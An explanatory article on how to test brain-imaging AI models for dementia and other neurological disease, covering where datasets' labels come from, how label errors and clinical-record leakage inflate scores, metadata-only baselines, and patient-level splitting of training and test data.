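A diagnosis lets a developer test whether a model can detect a disease that the patient has on the day of the scan. Testing prognosis requires records of what happened afterwards. *Clinically reported covert cerebrovascular disease and risk of neurological disease* follows 367,988 people in Scotland by linking their radiology reports to later hospital, prescription and death records. The researchers excluded anyone with a record of stroke, dementia or any of several other diseases before the scan or in the six months after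 it. Without the six-month gap, a model could be credited with predicting dementia that a patient already had when scanned.

Follow-up also ends at different times for different people. A patient last seen healthy after 14 months may have developed dementia in the 15th, so a tester can't count that patient as healthy. A common solution is the concordance index. It uses only pairs of patients in which it is clear who became ill first, and measures how often the model gave that person the higher risk. Like the AUC, it is 0.5 for random scoring.

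For strokes and tumours, expert outlines are enough to test whether a model finds the lesion. *A large public dataset of annotated clinical MRIs and metadata* (Liu, Leigh and colleagues, 2023) provides clinical information as well as annotated hospital scans of people with acute stroke. Testing predictions of recovery or survival also requires treatment records. Two people with the same blocked artery can recover very differently if doctors clear one patient's blockage within two hours and the other patient arrives too late for treatment. In brain cancer, surgeons tend to operate on fitter patients, so a model that seems to predict survival from the tumour may partly be predicting who had surgery.

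Demographic records let a tester compare performance between groups, such as men and women. Acquisition metadata help detect confounding that a tester might otherwise miss. For example, if most patients were scanned at 3 T and most controls at 1.5 T, a tester who knows the field strengths can compare patients with controls at each field strength.

### One dataset, several tests

The Knight Alzheimer Research Imaging (KARI) dataset shows how the same scans can support more tests as researchers link more records to them. *The Knight Alzheimer Research Imaging (KARI) dataset* (Hoagey, McKay and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,217 MRI and PET sessions from 1,645 people at Washington University in St. Louis. PET uses a small dose of a radioactive tracer, which in these scans attaches to amyloid or tau, the two proteins that build up in Alzheimer's disease.

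| Records available | What a tester can check | People |
|---|---|---|
| 3 T MRI only | Whether the software runs on every scan | 1,571 |
| Any brain imaging and a CDR score within two years | Detection of impairment | 1,643, of whom 523 were impaired at some point |
| MRI and memory and thinking tests within two years | Estimation of test performance | 1,467 |
| MRI and amyloid PET | Prediction of amyloid from an MRI scan | 1,306 |
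| MRI, amyloid PET and tau PET within one year | Estimation of the biological stage of the disease | 656 |
| Brain imaging and at least two CDR scores | Prediction of decline | 1,296, of whom 114 only got worse |

More specific tests have data from far fewer people. If a model correctly predicted 80% of the 114 declines, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points either way, even if the developer used none of those people for training. Scores improved for another 25 people and fluctuated for 25 more, so the tester also has to decide what counts as decline.

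Some clinical records become available years after the scans. The A4 trial tested an Alzheimer's drug in people without symptoms, and its companion study, LEARN, followed similar people who did not receive it. *Advancing open science in Alzheimer's disease clinical trials* describes how the two studies released their data in phases, starting with the baseline data and releasing the full follow-up in 2024. Researchers could at first use the scans only to test how well AI assesses a person's current state, but the follow-up data let them also test how well it predicts prognosis.

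Diagnoses and scores can change between releases, so a published result should name the version of the data. The Knight ADRC in St. Louis releases fixed snapshots for this purpose. Its *ADRC Data Freeze Ending 2026-03-31* covers data collected since August 1979 and requires an approved data use agreement. OASIS-3 comes from the same centre, so the centre's KARI data aren't an independent test for a model trained on OASIS-3.

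### Where the labels come from

For dementia, the label is usually a clinician's diagnosis, but centres reach it in different ways. Some US Alzheimer's centres use a panel of experts and others a single physician, although all generally follow standard criteria, according to *Characteristics of patients misdiagnosed with Alzheimer’s disease and their medication use*.

Experts also disagree about diagnoses. *Improving the identification of dementia with Lewy bodies* reports a kappa of 0.56 between raters at the first assessment, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The study included 22 people whose autopsies showed both Alzheimer's disease and Lewy body disease, another protein disorder that causes dementia. None was diagnosed with both diseases at the first assessment, and only five were at the last.

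Psychiatric datasets have no autopsy finding to confirm a diagnosis. In *The Transdiagnostic Connectome Project* (Chopra, Cocuzza and colleagues, 2025), psychologists or supervised research assistants conducted structured interviews with 241 people and found that 148 met the criteria for a psychiatric illness. Testing a model on these scans therefore measures only how well its predictions match the interview diagnoses.

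Biomarkers are more direct evidence of disease. According to the review *Alzheimer's disease*, before spinal fluid tests, PET scans and blood tests became available, the only definitive test in a living patient was a brain biopsy, which doctors rarely performed. But a biomarker label depends on a cut-off. Hoagey and colleagues set their amyloid cut-off at 18.42 on the Centiloid scale, where 0 is typical of healthy young adults and 100 of people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's dementia. They derived it by fitting a statistical model to data from their own participants, so another group could reasonably choose a different value, which would change the labels of some people near the cut-off. Amyloid can also build up years before symptoms, so a model that correctly detects it hasn't necessarily detected dementia.

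An autopsy can show which proteins were present and where, but only for people whose brains were donated. The scan may also have been taken years earlier, before some of the damage appeared.

Billing and other administrative codes, and labels that software extracts from written reports, are much cheaper. They make datasets of hundreds of thousands of people possible, but they are usually less direct evidence of disease.

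### How often is a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease right?

Many papers cite a sensitivity of about 71–87% and a specificity of 44–71% for the clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. These figures come from *Accuracy of the Clinical Diagnosis of Alzheimer Disease at National Institute on Aging Alzheimer Disease Centers, 2005–2010* (Beach et al., 2012), which compared the clinical diagnoses of 919 people with dementia at US specialist centres with their autopsy findings. The figures are ranges because the study used stricter and looser definitions of both the clinical diagnosis and the autopsy finding. A specificity of 44% means that clinicians diagnosed Alzheimer's disease in more than half of the people whose dementia had another cause.

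Later studies give a similar range of sensitivities but very different specificities.

| Study | People | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach and colleagues, US | 919 | 71–87% | 44–71% |
| *On gaps of clinical diagnosis of dementia subtypes*, at mild dementia | 1,368 | 86% | 37% |
| *Neuropathological diagnoses and clinical correlates in older adults in Brazil* | 287 | 83% | 47% |
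| Vöglein and colleagues, Germany | 455 | 77% | 90% |

The German specificity is the outlier, probably because of the study's design. Vöglein, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of clinical diagnosis in neurodegenerative diseases*, included only people with one of nine neurodegenerative diseases, some of which, such as Huntington's, are easy to tell apart from Alzheimer's. They excluded people whose dementia came mainly from damaged blood vessels. In the Brazilian study, about a quarter of the people with dementia had vascular damage alone, and doctors often diagnosed them with Alzheimer's. When a patient's diagnosis had changed over time, Vöglein and colleagues also used the correct one if any doctor had made it, which makes the doctors look more accurate. But they included no autopsies after 2017, so clinics that now use biomarkers may do better.

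The low US specificity in *On gaps of clinical diagnosis of dementia subtypes* instead reflects mixed disease. At the mild stage, doctors diagnosed 996 people with Alzheimer's disease alone. Autopsies found Alzheimer's alone in 507 of them and both Alzheimer's and Lewy body disease in another 371. The diagnosis was therefore correct for 51% of them if it had to match the autopsy exactly, but for 88% if Alzheimer's only had to be present. Many open datasets have one diagnosis column, which forces people with mixed disease into a single category.

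Diagnosis is also harder early in the disease. In the same study, doctors correctly identified only 57% of people who had Alzheimer's alone and a CDR of 0.5. In Lepcha and colleagues' OASIS-3 test, two thirds of the Alzheimer's group had a CDR of 0.5, so incorrect labels may explain some of the model's apparent mistakes.

The reliability of a clinical diagnosis also depends on the type of symptoms. *Posterior cortical atrophy and logopenic variant primary progressive aphasia* covers 6,363 people and reports that autopsies confirmed 58–80% of diagnoses of probable Alzheimer's dementia, depending on the threshold. For posterior cortical atrophy, which mainly affects vision, the range was 81–96%. A test set of people with this rarer syndrome would have more accurate diagnostic labels, but it would be less representative of patients at an ordinary memory clinic.

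### What label errors do to a model's score

Suppose 200 people with dementia attend a clinic. Half have Alzheimer's disease and half have dementia from another cause. The clinicians diagnose Alzheimer's with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%, both within the ranges Beach and colleagues found.

| True cause | Clinicians diagnose Alzheimer's | Clinicians diagnose something else |
|---|---|---|
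| Alzheimer's disease | 80 | 20 |
| Another disease | 40 | 60 |

A perfect model would flag exactly the 100 people who really have Alzheimer's disease. The clinicians diagnosed Alzheimer's in 120 people, and the model would flag 80 of them. If a tester used those diagnoses as the reference standard, the model's measured sensitivity would be 80/120, or 67%. The model would clear 60 of the 80 people without the diagnosis, so its measured specificity would be 60/80, or 75%.

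A second model has a true sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and its errors are independent of the clinicians'. It flags 72 of the 80 people the clinicians correctly diagnosed with Alzheimer's and 4 of the 40 they wrongly diagnosed with it, so its measured sensitivity is 76/120, or 63%. The same calculation gives a specificity of 70%. A third model reproduces every clinical diagnosis, right or wrong.

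| Model | True sensitivity and specificity | Measured sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100%, 100% | 67%, 75% |
| Good, with independent mistakes | 90%, 90% | 63%, 70% |
| Copies the clinicians | 80%, 60% | 100%, 100% |

The worst of the three models gets a perfect score. The 10-point difference between the other two shrinks to about 3 points in sensitivity (before rounding) and 5 in specificity, so showing which is better would take a much larger test.

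The third model is an extreme case, but real models can partly resemble it. If doctors relied on shrinkage of the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory, to diagnose Alzheimer's disease, a model trained on their diagnoses will learn to rely on it too. It will repeat some of their mistakes, and the test will count those mistakes as correct. The problem is worse if the model also receives a clinical score that doctors used to make the diagnosis.

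The effect is smaller in the many studies that compare people with Alzheimer's disease with healthy volunteers, because clinicians rarely confuse the two. For harder comparisons, a developer can train a model on the clinical labels and then test the final version on people who also have a PET result or an autopsy. If the model scores higher against these better labels, errors in the clinical labels probably explain some of its apparent mistakes.

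### BIND: labels from a language model

BIND has 1.8 million scans from about 39,000 patients, far too many for doctors to label by hand, so Maschke and colleagues used a language model to read the radiology reports. The model, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, has 8 billion parameters and had already been adapted to medical text.

The model first classified each report by whether it concerned the brain and whether it described anything abnormal. It labelled 84,960 reports (87%) as brain-related. It then listed every finding with details such as location and severity, and matched each one to a list of 150 subcategories that neurologists had condensed from more than 300,000 findings. The same model then checked whether the report explicitly mentioned each finding. This check can remove invented findings, but it can't recover those the model missed, and a model may well repeat its own misreading.

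A neurologist then assessed the results on 1,000 randomly selected reports, but the preprint gives no accuracy figure from this check. Its accuracies of 94.7% for the Boston hospitals and 84.6% for Stanford are for a separate program that identifies the type of MRI sequence. The team had also used 1,000 random samples to improve the prompts, and it isn't clear whether these were the same reports. If they were, the check would overstate the model's accuracy.

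Maschke and colleagues warn users not to treat the extracted labels as clinical ground truth. They recommend using the labels to find patients of interest, then confirming each finding in the full report, which BIND includes.

This advice matters most for rare diseases. Suppose one in 200 of the 84,960 reports describes a particular tumour, and the language model flags all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the other reports. That gives 425 real cases and about 845 false ones. The extraction would be 99% accurate, yet two thirds of the flagged reports would describe patients without the tumour. Someone could correct this by reading the 1,270 flagged reports instead of all 84,960.

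Even perfect extraction recovers only what the radiologist wrote. A model tested on these labels might find a subtle tumour that the radiologist missed and be marked wrong for it.

### Scotland: labels from health records

Scotland's Brain Health Data depend less on radiology reports because they also include what happened to patients elsewhere in the health service. *A large dataset of brain imaging linked to health systems data* (Camilleri, Gouzou and colleagues, 2026) describes scans of 830,884 people from 2010 to 2018, linked to 356 million events such as prescriptions, hospital visits and deaths.

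The team identified dementia from diagnostic codes in these records. For Alzheimer's disease, they also accepted a prescription for an Alzheimer's drug. If a person had codes for several types of dementia, the team used the most frequent one. Anyone with no mention of dementia in any record could be used as a control.

This method can mislabel people in several ways. Some older people have undiagnosed dementia and would count as controls. Doctors also prescribe some Alzheimer's drugs for dementia with Lewy bodies. The "possible dementia" category includes the code F05.0, which means delirium without dementia, so a tester who wants clear cases should leave the category out.

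The records are better suited to prediction. The team selected people whose scan was more than a year before their dementia diagnosis and matched each to a control of the same sex and almost the same age. The matching makes it harder for a model to succeed just by recognising old brains. But half of the test group later developed dementia, so, as with other balanced test sets, the proportion of warnings that were correct wouldn't apply to an ordinary clinic.

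Camilleri and colleagues used another language program, EdIE-R, to read the reports, mainly to exclude tumours, bleeding and scans of other body parts. Its developers had validated it on Scottish reports before this project. Such checks need to cover different places because doctors' writing varies between them. *Understanding the performance and reliability of NLP tools* compared four programs on stroke labels, using 750 hand-labelled reports from the Fife region, the most that could be labelled in the time available.

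| | BIND | Brain Health Data | KARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is included | Patients with a brain scan and an EEG or sleep study | Adults with a head scan in Scotland's health service | Volunteers in studies of ageing and Alzheimer's disease |
| Main source of labels | Language model reading radiology reports | Diagnostic codes and prescriptions | Clinical assessments and PET, with some autopsies |
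| Most useful for | Testing agreement with radiologists on many conditions | Predicting later dementia in ordinary patients | Testing Alzheimer's models against several kinds of evidence |
| Main weakness | No published accuracy for the labels | Undiagnosed patients count as controls | Small numbers for many tests |

For an Alzheimer's model, it would be sensible to use KARI first to check whether the model detects the disease, then the Scottish data to check whether it still works on routine scans. BIND would be a better choice for a model meant to flag many kinds of abnormality, provided someone checks the reports behind the test labels.

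### Missing records and missing people

Testers often keep only the patients who have every record the test needs, which can bias the results because the gaps often aren't random. In Chopra and colleagues' psychiatric dataset, all 241 people completed the first resting scan, but at most 224 completed both runs of an attention task in the scanner. If the people who dropped out were more unwell, a test on the rest would be too easy. The dataset reports how much data is missing for every questionnaire, which at least lets users look for such patterns.

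Acquisition metadata also have gaps. In the Scottish data, the body-part field is empty in 54% of MRI series. The hospital field is nearly always filled in, but different spellings of the same name count as different hospitals, so users have to standardise the names before comparing sites. Each field needed separate approval, because details that help in testing an AI can also help someone identify a patient.

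How people are selected for a dataset can matter even more. The Boston patients in BIND all had an EEG, usually because a doctor had some reason to investigate their brain activity, so those with normal scans are not the same as healthy volunteers. The Stanford patients had sleep studies, so a model could appear to distinguish seizures from sleep disorders when it was only identifying which hospital each scan came from.

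By contrast, only about 17% of KARI's participants came through a physician's referral. Participants had almost 16 years of education on average, and the centre deliberately recruited people with a family history of Alzheimer's disease. A model might perform well on this group but poorly on patients who have less education or several other illnesses.

Some groups in KARI are too small to test a model on. The dataset has only 10 Asian participants, perhaps three of them impaired, so it can't show whether a model works for Asian patients. It has 245 Black participants, 15% of the total, a share that Hoagey and colleagues say matches the St. Louis area. If about a third of them are impaired, as in the whole cohort, a measured sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

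BIND has about 2,500 Black and 2,400 Asian patients, but its labels are less certain, and having more patients doesn't make them more certain. If doctors miss a disease more often in one group, a model that works equally well for everyone can appear to work worse for that group.

### Can a model use sex or race as a shortcut?

*Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues, 2025) first tested whether image models could recognise a person's sex or race from a skull-stripped MRI scan. Two types of network were trained on ADNI, OASIS-3 and a dataset of healthy adults. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive predictions that are correct, was 0.87 to 0.94 for sex. For race, it was at least 0.97 for White people and 0.77 to 0.93 for Black people. The ADNI test included only 17 Black participants, so its figures are rough.

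A model that can recognise sex won't necessarily use it to diagnose Alzheimer's disease. To test whether it does, the team built unbalanced training sets from ADNI, in which most people with Alzheimer's disease were of one sex and most healthy people were of the other. The test set had the opposite pattern, so a model that had learned to use sex as a clue would make more errors. The team kept the overall proportion of people with Alzheimer's disease the same as in their balanced comparison.

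Performance fell clearly, especially for people with Alzheimer's disease. Accuracy generally dropped for combinations of sex and diagnosis that were rare in training and rose for common ones, as it would if the models used sex as a shortcut. The effect of race was weaker, but this doesn't show that race is a less serious problem, because ADNI had too few Black participants to create an equally strong imbalance or run a second version of the experiment.

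The researchers also compared the brain regions that the biased models relied on with those that the sex and race models used. Five of the six comparisons showed a significant correlation, but the method subtracted the same baseline from both sides of each comparison, which can create a correlation by itself. In a test that accounted for this, only three of the six were significant. The drop in accuracy is therefore stronger evidence of a shortcut than the brain maps.

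The experiment shows what a severe imbalance can do, but it doesn't measure how much bias an ordinary ADNI model has. Milder imbalances are common. In KARI, for example, women make up 59% of the unimpaired participants and 47% of the impaired ones, so a model trained on it could gain a little accuracy by treating male brains as more likely to be impaired.

Comparing overall accuracy for men and women might not reveal this. Suppose a test dataset includes 100 healthy and 100 impaired people of each sex. If the model correctly classifies 90 of the impaired men and 70 of the healthy men, but 70 of the impaired women and 90 of the healthy women, its accuracy is 80% for both sexes. The tester has to report sensitivity and specificity separately for each sex to see that the model misses 30% of impaired women but only 10% of impaired men.

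## When does the clinical record give the answer away?

Linked clinical records supply the correct answers (labels) for a test, but developers also use them as model inputs. Some of these inputs cause label leakage, meaning that they give the model the label it has to predict or information that helped to decide it. Developers can check for leakage by asking whether a clinician would know each input at the time of prediction, before anyone has decided the label.

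According to *Label leakage unmasked*, the labels in two public autism screening datasets come from a questionnaire score, and the questionnaire answers are also available as inputs. A model can therefore do well by recovering the scoring rule, without learning anything else about autism.

### How the answer gets in

The clinical record gives the answer away most obviously when it includes a test that doctors used to make the diagnosis. In OASIS-2, a collection of repeated MRI visits by 150 older people, the diagnostic groups come from the CDR score. Ghiasi, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable machine learning for predicting longitudinal dementia status*, reviewed earlier work on the dataset and found several studies that had given their models the CDR, one of which reached 99% accuracy. Without the CDR, and with each patient's visits kept together in either the training or the test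 data, the team's own most accurate model reached about 70%. Leakage of the CDR may not explain the whole difference. The 99% study had merged two of the dataset's three groups, and it may have had the same patients in training and testing, which also inflates scores, according to Young, Gates and colleagues (2025) in *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis*.

Measurements taken after the outcome also give the answer away, and software can introduce them unnoticed when it fills gaps in a table. If a patient has no memory score from the first visit, copying one back from a visit two years later may reveal that the patient has since developed dementia. In *Leakage-Controlled Multimodal Learning for Diagnosis and Progression Prediction in Alzheimer's Disease Research*, the researchers filled gaps only with values from earlier visits. They also used a check that other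 developers could copy. For 60 randomly chosen people, they deleted every visit after a given date, recalculated the inputs up to that date and required them to match the originals. They checked the model's predictions for 40 people in much the same way.

Treatment reveals what a doctor has already concluded. ADHD-200, a public collection of brain scans from young people with and without attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), includes medication history where the hospital recorded it. The percentages in Brown, Sidhu and colleagues (2012), *ADHD-200 Global Competition*, imply that 68 of 668 training participants had taken medication and that 59 of those 68 had ADHD. A model could diagnose ADHD in everyone who had taken medication and be right about 87% of them, but this would not help a child no doctor has assessed. The problem is more direct in Scotland's Brain Health Data, where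 a prescription for an Alzheimer's drug can itself decide the label.

Missing entries can also be informative. In the same ADHD data, medication history is missing for 40% of participants with the combined type of ADHD but only 17% of those with the inattentive type, perhaps because hospitals kept different records. A model could use these gaps to help tell the two types apart.

ADNI's blood-marker tables use the code −4 for a result that is unavailable and −5 for a test that was not done. If a developer leaves these codes in the data, the model receives a record of which tests the staff skipped. Xu and Costen (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Multiclass Classification of Cognitive Stages*, removed everyone with such a code. The 92 people they removed were younger on average and less likely to carry APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Removing them made little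 difference here, since putting them back with median values in the gaps changed the AUC by at most 0.009.

### How ADNI's tests define its groups

ADNI's doctors sort people into normal, mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's groups partly by their scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a 30-point test of orientation, memory, attention and language. They also use the Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR), their own judgement and a separate memory test. A model given MMSE or CDR scores can therefore learn much of the rule that doctors use to assign the label.

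Xu and Costen measured the size of this effect using blood markers rather than scans. They trained models to sort 655 ADNI participants into the three groups. The best AUC, averaged over the groups, was 0.954 for models that used only the MMSE, a detailed version of the CDR and the Functional Activities Questionnaire (FAQ), which covers everyday tasks. It was 0.746 for models that used blood markers, age, sex, education and APOE4. Combining all the inputs gave 0.956, which was not significantly better than the three tests alone.

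The blood markers added almost nothing to the clinical tests, but someone who saw only the last two figures would conclude that combining them works very well. A scan can also look more valuable than it is when a model combines it with clinical data. In *Clinical Pathways Matter for Multimodal Deep Learning in Early Alzheimers Disease Detection* (2026), a model using MRI alone had an AUC of 0.63, and one that also received the MMSE, age and sex had an AUC of 0.91. The difference shows how much the clinical data add to the scan. Measuring what the scan adds would require the AUC for the MMSE, age and sex alone.

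Leakage may also make the image part of a model worse. Nicolae and Mocanu (2026), in *Anatomical Grounding and Leakage-Aware Multimodal Contrastive Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Classification*, classified 37 of 63 ADNI test scans correctly from images alone, and 55 when the model also received cognitive scores. They also tested the image part of two combined models on its own. One had been trained to match its summary of each scan to the same person's cognitive scores, and the other to match it to the person's brain-region volumes. When separating people with MCI from cognitively normal people, the version trained with volumes classified 31 of 42 scans correctly, while the version trained with cognitive scores classified 22 correctly, which is close to chance.

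Nicolae and Mocanu suggest that the cognitive scores almost determined the label, so training did little to teach the image-processing part of the model to detect brain shrinkage. They trained each version of the model only once, and the confidence intervals overlap, so the finding needs a larger test.

Cognitive tests are still informative, because they measure impairment and a clinic would usually have the scores before making a diagnosis. But a label that depends on the tests can't be used to measure how informative they are. A tester who wants to keep them as inputs needs a label that doesn't depend on them, such as an amyloid PET result or an autopsy finding.

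### A study that left the diagnostic tests out

Warren and Moustafa's *Functional and Clinical* (January 2026) avoided the most obvious circularity by withholding from its model the MMSE, the CDR and the memory test that ADNI's doctors had used for diagnosis. The researchers randomly selected 26 people with Alzheimer's disease and 26 cognitively normal people from ADNI's second phase. For each person, the model received six scores from five other clinical tests and four brain maps from functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Because the sample was small, the researchers trained the model 52 times, each time on 51 people, and tested it on the person left out.

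The combined model classified 47 of the 52 people correctly (90%). The same network using fMRI alone got 30 right (58%), with a 95% interval from about 44% to 70%, so it may have been no better than guessing. Adding clinical tests clearly improved a weak fMRI model, but the study doesn't show that fMRI adds anything to the tests, because the researchers didn't test a model that used the tests alone. They had planned a statistical analysis of the clinical data for comparison but judged the sample too small.

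The remaining tests were also close substitutes for the excluded ones. They included the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short screening test much like the MMSE, and the FAQ, which Xu and Costen count among the tests that inform ADNI's diagnoses. A clinic could reasonably use these tests before diagnosis. But ADNI's doctors assigned people to the two groups partly based on their memory and thinking, so other tests of memory and thinking will easily separate the groups.

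### When the same score is allowed

An MMSE score can give the answer away when a model has to give today's diagnosis, because doctors used today's score to help make that diagnosis. The same score is a fair input for predicting decline over the next three years, because the doctor already knows it and the outcome will be based on later assessments.

*Leakage-Controlled Multimodal Learning for Diagnosis and Progression Prediction in Alzheimer's Disease Research* sets separate rules for diagnosis and forecasting. For diagnosis, the model receives no cognitive or functional test results. For forecasting, it may use them and, for ADNI participants, a current MCI diagnosis. The researchers exclude the CDR from both tasks because it defines the groups in OASIS-2, one of their datasets. This is stricter than necessary for forecasting, since a CDR score from the first visit is also known in advance.

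What a study excludes also depends on where its labels come from. In *Optimizing Neuropsychological Assessments for Cognitive, Behavioral, and Functional Impairment Classification*, the CDR was the reference standard, so the researchers removed it from the inputs but kept the MMSE.

### Who counts as a converter?

Many forecasting studies compare people with MCI who go on to develop dementia (converters) with people whose MCI remains stable. Defining these groups requires a time limit and a rule for people who leave the study early. In the leakage-controlled study, someone is classed as progressing if a later visit within three years records a more severe stage, and as stable only if no such change appears during at least 2.85 years of follow-up. The outcome is unknown for anyone who leaves sooner without progressing.

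Suppose 100 people have MCI and ten of them develop dementia in each of the next three years. After the first year, 40 people who are typical of the whole group leave the study. Four of them have already developed dementia, and eight more will after leaving.

A developer who counts everyone without a recorded conversion as stable gets 22 converters and 78 stable people, eight of whom are mislabelled. Treating the 36 people who left without a recorded conversion as unknown removes those errors, but it leaves 22 converters among 64 people, or 34%, when the true rate is 30%. Converters are overrepresented because one year of follow-up can be enough to identify them, while confirming that someone is stable always takes longer. Methods that use all of each person's available follow-up can correct for this.

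The length of the record can itself be a clue to the diagnosis. In *AT-Attn* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the label is the diagnosis at a person's last visit, and some models received a list of the visits that person attended. If people tend to stop attending once they have dementia, a model could treat a short record as evidence of dementia.

### What does the scan add?

To test whether the clinical record gives the answer away, a developer can train a metadata-only baseline, which uses only the clinical data, and a second model that also uses the scan. The developer can then report the difference in their performance on the same test patients.

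The best-known example comes from the ADHD-200 competition of 2011. Entrants received scans and personal data from 776 participants and had to classify 197 others as having combined-type ADHD, inattentive-type ADHD or no ADHD. The organisers withheld the test participants' medication status and symptom scores, which would have been the most obvious clues to their diagnoses. Brown and colleagues, at the University of Alberta, tried many ways of using the fMRI scans but got their best results without them. They submitted a simple model that used only hospital site, age, sex, handedness and IQ.

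In the ADHD-200 competition, an entry that used no brain scans had the highest accuracy of the 21 entries, 62.5%, and scored 124 points out of 195. The best entry using scans scored 119, according to *The ADHD-200 Consortium* (2012). The organisers named the team with the best scan-based entry the winner because they had intended entrants to use imaging.

A doctor could know a patient's age, sex and IQ before making a diagnosis, so these aren't leaks. They helped because of the mix of people in the dataset. In the training data, 79% of participants with ADHD were male, compared with 53% of controls, and their average IQ was 106, compared with 114 for controls. Site was a shortcut, because two of the hospitals had contributed only controls to the training data. The organisers also discuss a more serious concern, that models using scans might be detecting the effects of sex or IQ on the brain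 rather than ADHD.

A result can look better than it is when it is compared with the wrong baseline. *Using Functional or Structural Magnetic Resonance Images and Personal Characteristic Data* reports an accuracy of 69.6% in separating ADHD from controls, using structural scans and personal data. It presents this as 7.1 points better than the competition's best result of 62.5%, but that result came from sorting participants into three groups without using scans. On the two-group task, Brown and colleagues had already reached 69.0% with personal data alone, on the 171 test participants whose diagnoses were public. In a test of that size, the 0.6-point difference is about one more correct diagnosis.

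Recent Alzheimer's studies have found similarly small gains. In *Multimodal Cross-Attention Deep Learning for Explainable Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, Brima, Atemkeng and colleagues (2026) trained models on ADNI to distinguish normal people, people with MCI and people with Alzheimer's disease, and also tested them on OASIS-3. Du and colleagues used data from repeated visits by 1,520 ADNI patients for the same three-way task. The table gives AUCs, and for Brima and colleagues the last column shows the result from the better of two ways of combining the inputs.

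| Study and test data | Scan alone | Clinical data alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brima and colleagues, ADNI | 0.764 | 0.879 | 0.855 |
| Brima and colleagues, OASIS-3 | 0.910 | 0.798 | 0.909 |
| Du and colleagues, ADNI | 0.627 | 0.870 | 0.873 |

On ADNI, adding the scan lowered the AUC in one study and raised it by less than 0.004 in the other. The scan seems to do much better on OASIS-3, but that result should be read with some caution. Brima and colleagues' scan-only models, trained to separate two groups at a time, reached an AUC on OASIS-3 of only 0.671 for distinguishing normal people from those with MCI and 0.567 for distinguishing MCI from Alzheimer's disease.

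The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. Du and colleagues' neural network trained on cognitive scores alone had an AUC of 0.840, and their combined model improved on it by 0.033. The 0.870 in the table comes from a standard method for tabular data that also received age, education, APOE4, other background details and the record of visits. The combined model improves on this stronger baseline by only about 0.003.

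A leaky baseline has the opposite effect. If the clinical data already contain most of the answer, even a very informative scan can add little. The MMSE was the most influential clinical input in Brima and colleagues' models, and they acknowledge that it is closely related to the diagnosis, so their ADNI comparison may underestimate the scan's value. Developers need to remove the leaks before measuring what the scan adds.

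Scans can add useful information when the clinical inputs are less directly related to the label. *Multimodal Ordinal Modeling of Alzheimer's Disease Severity* (2026) combined MRI with demographic and genetic data to predict CDR stage, and the combined predictions agreed with the true stage better than predictions from either source alone.

### One patient's timeline

Suppose a 71-year-old woman with memory complaints joins a research cohort. Doctors diagnose mild cognitive impairment (MCI) at her first visit, in month 0, and dementia in month 30. A developer uses her record to test two models. The first has to identify her diagnosis at month 0, and the second has to predict, as of month 0, whether she will have dementia by month 36.

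| Month | Item in her record | Diagnosis in month 0 | Forecast from month 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Age, sex and education | Allowed | Allowed |
| 0 | MRI scan | Allowed | Allowed |
| 0 | MMSE of 26, CDR of 0.5 | Not allowed: doctors used them to make the diagnosis | Allowed |
| 0 | Diagnosis of MCI | Not allowed: this is the answer | Allowed |
| 0 | Spinal fluid test not done | Allowed only if clinics skip the test for the same reasons | Allowed on the same condition |
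| 1 | Amyloid PET result | Not allowed: not yet available | Not allowed: not yet available |
| 6 | Prescription for donepezil, an Alzheimer's drug | Not allowed: reveals what doctors concluded | Not allowed: comes after the prediction |
| 12 | MMSE of 23 | Not allowed: comes after the prediction | Not allowed: comes after the prediction |
| 30 | Diagnosis of dementia | Not allowed: comes after the prediction | Not allowed: this is the answer |
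| 36 | Total number of visits | Not allowed: depends on later events | Not allowed: depends on later events |

If she had left the cohort in month 20, before the dementia diagnosis, the developer could still use her record to test the first model, but her outcome for the second would be unknown.

The developer could also have the model make its forecast at month 12, when the PET result, the second MMSE score and the prescription would all be known. The prescription could still be a problem, because a model could score well by repeating the doctor's suspicion that the patient was getting worse. Running the test with and without the prescription would show how much the model depends on that suspicion.

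## How do the same images and patients end up in both training and test sets?

Public image collections often contain repeated images and patients, so a model can learn test answers during training even if it receives no clinical data. A random split can put one copy of an image in the training set and another in the test set. Most collections also include many slices or several visits from each patient, so all of a patient's images need to stay in the same set. In merged collections, if the tumour scans all come from one source, as they appear to in BrainScape, a model can infer the diagnosis from signs of where an image came from, even if it has never seen that patient.

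Deleting duplicates does not solve the other two problems. Suppose hospital A supplies tumour patients, hospital B supplies healthy people, and each person has 13 different slices, so there are no duplicates to delete. If a random split sends 80% of slices to training, the chance that none of the other 12 slices from a test slice's person is in the training set is 0.2¹², or about four in a billion. Even with three slices per person, the chance is only 0.2², or 4%. Splitting by patient keeps each person's slices in one set, but every tumour image still comes from hospital A, so a model can get every answer right by recognising that hospital's images.

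### Splitting one person's slices

Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues measured how much splitting data by slice inflates accuracy in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification* (2021). They trained three 2D networks on T1 slices from equal numbers of patients and healthy people, so chance accuracy was 50%. They split each dataset once by person and once by slice. The ranges in the table cover the three networks.

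| Dataset | Accuracy, split by person | Accuracy, split by slice |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, 200 people from OASIS | 66–69% | 94–99% |
| Alzheimer's, random samples of 34 of those people | 54–57% | 99% |
| Alzheimer's, 200 people from ADNI | 66–70% | 95–97% |
| Early Parkinson's, 200 people | 47–48% | 94–96% |
| The 200 OASIS people with random labels | 49–53% | 94–96% |

For the last row, Yagis and colleagues labelled each person "patient" or "healthy" at random, so the labels held no information about disease. The networks could reach about 95% accuracy only by matching test slices to training slices from the same person and reusing that person's label. The Parkinson's row shows the same effect with real diagnoses. The networks couldn't detect the disease at all in new people, but splitting the data by slice made them look excellent.

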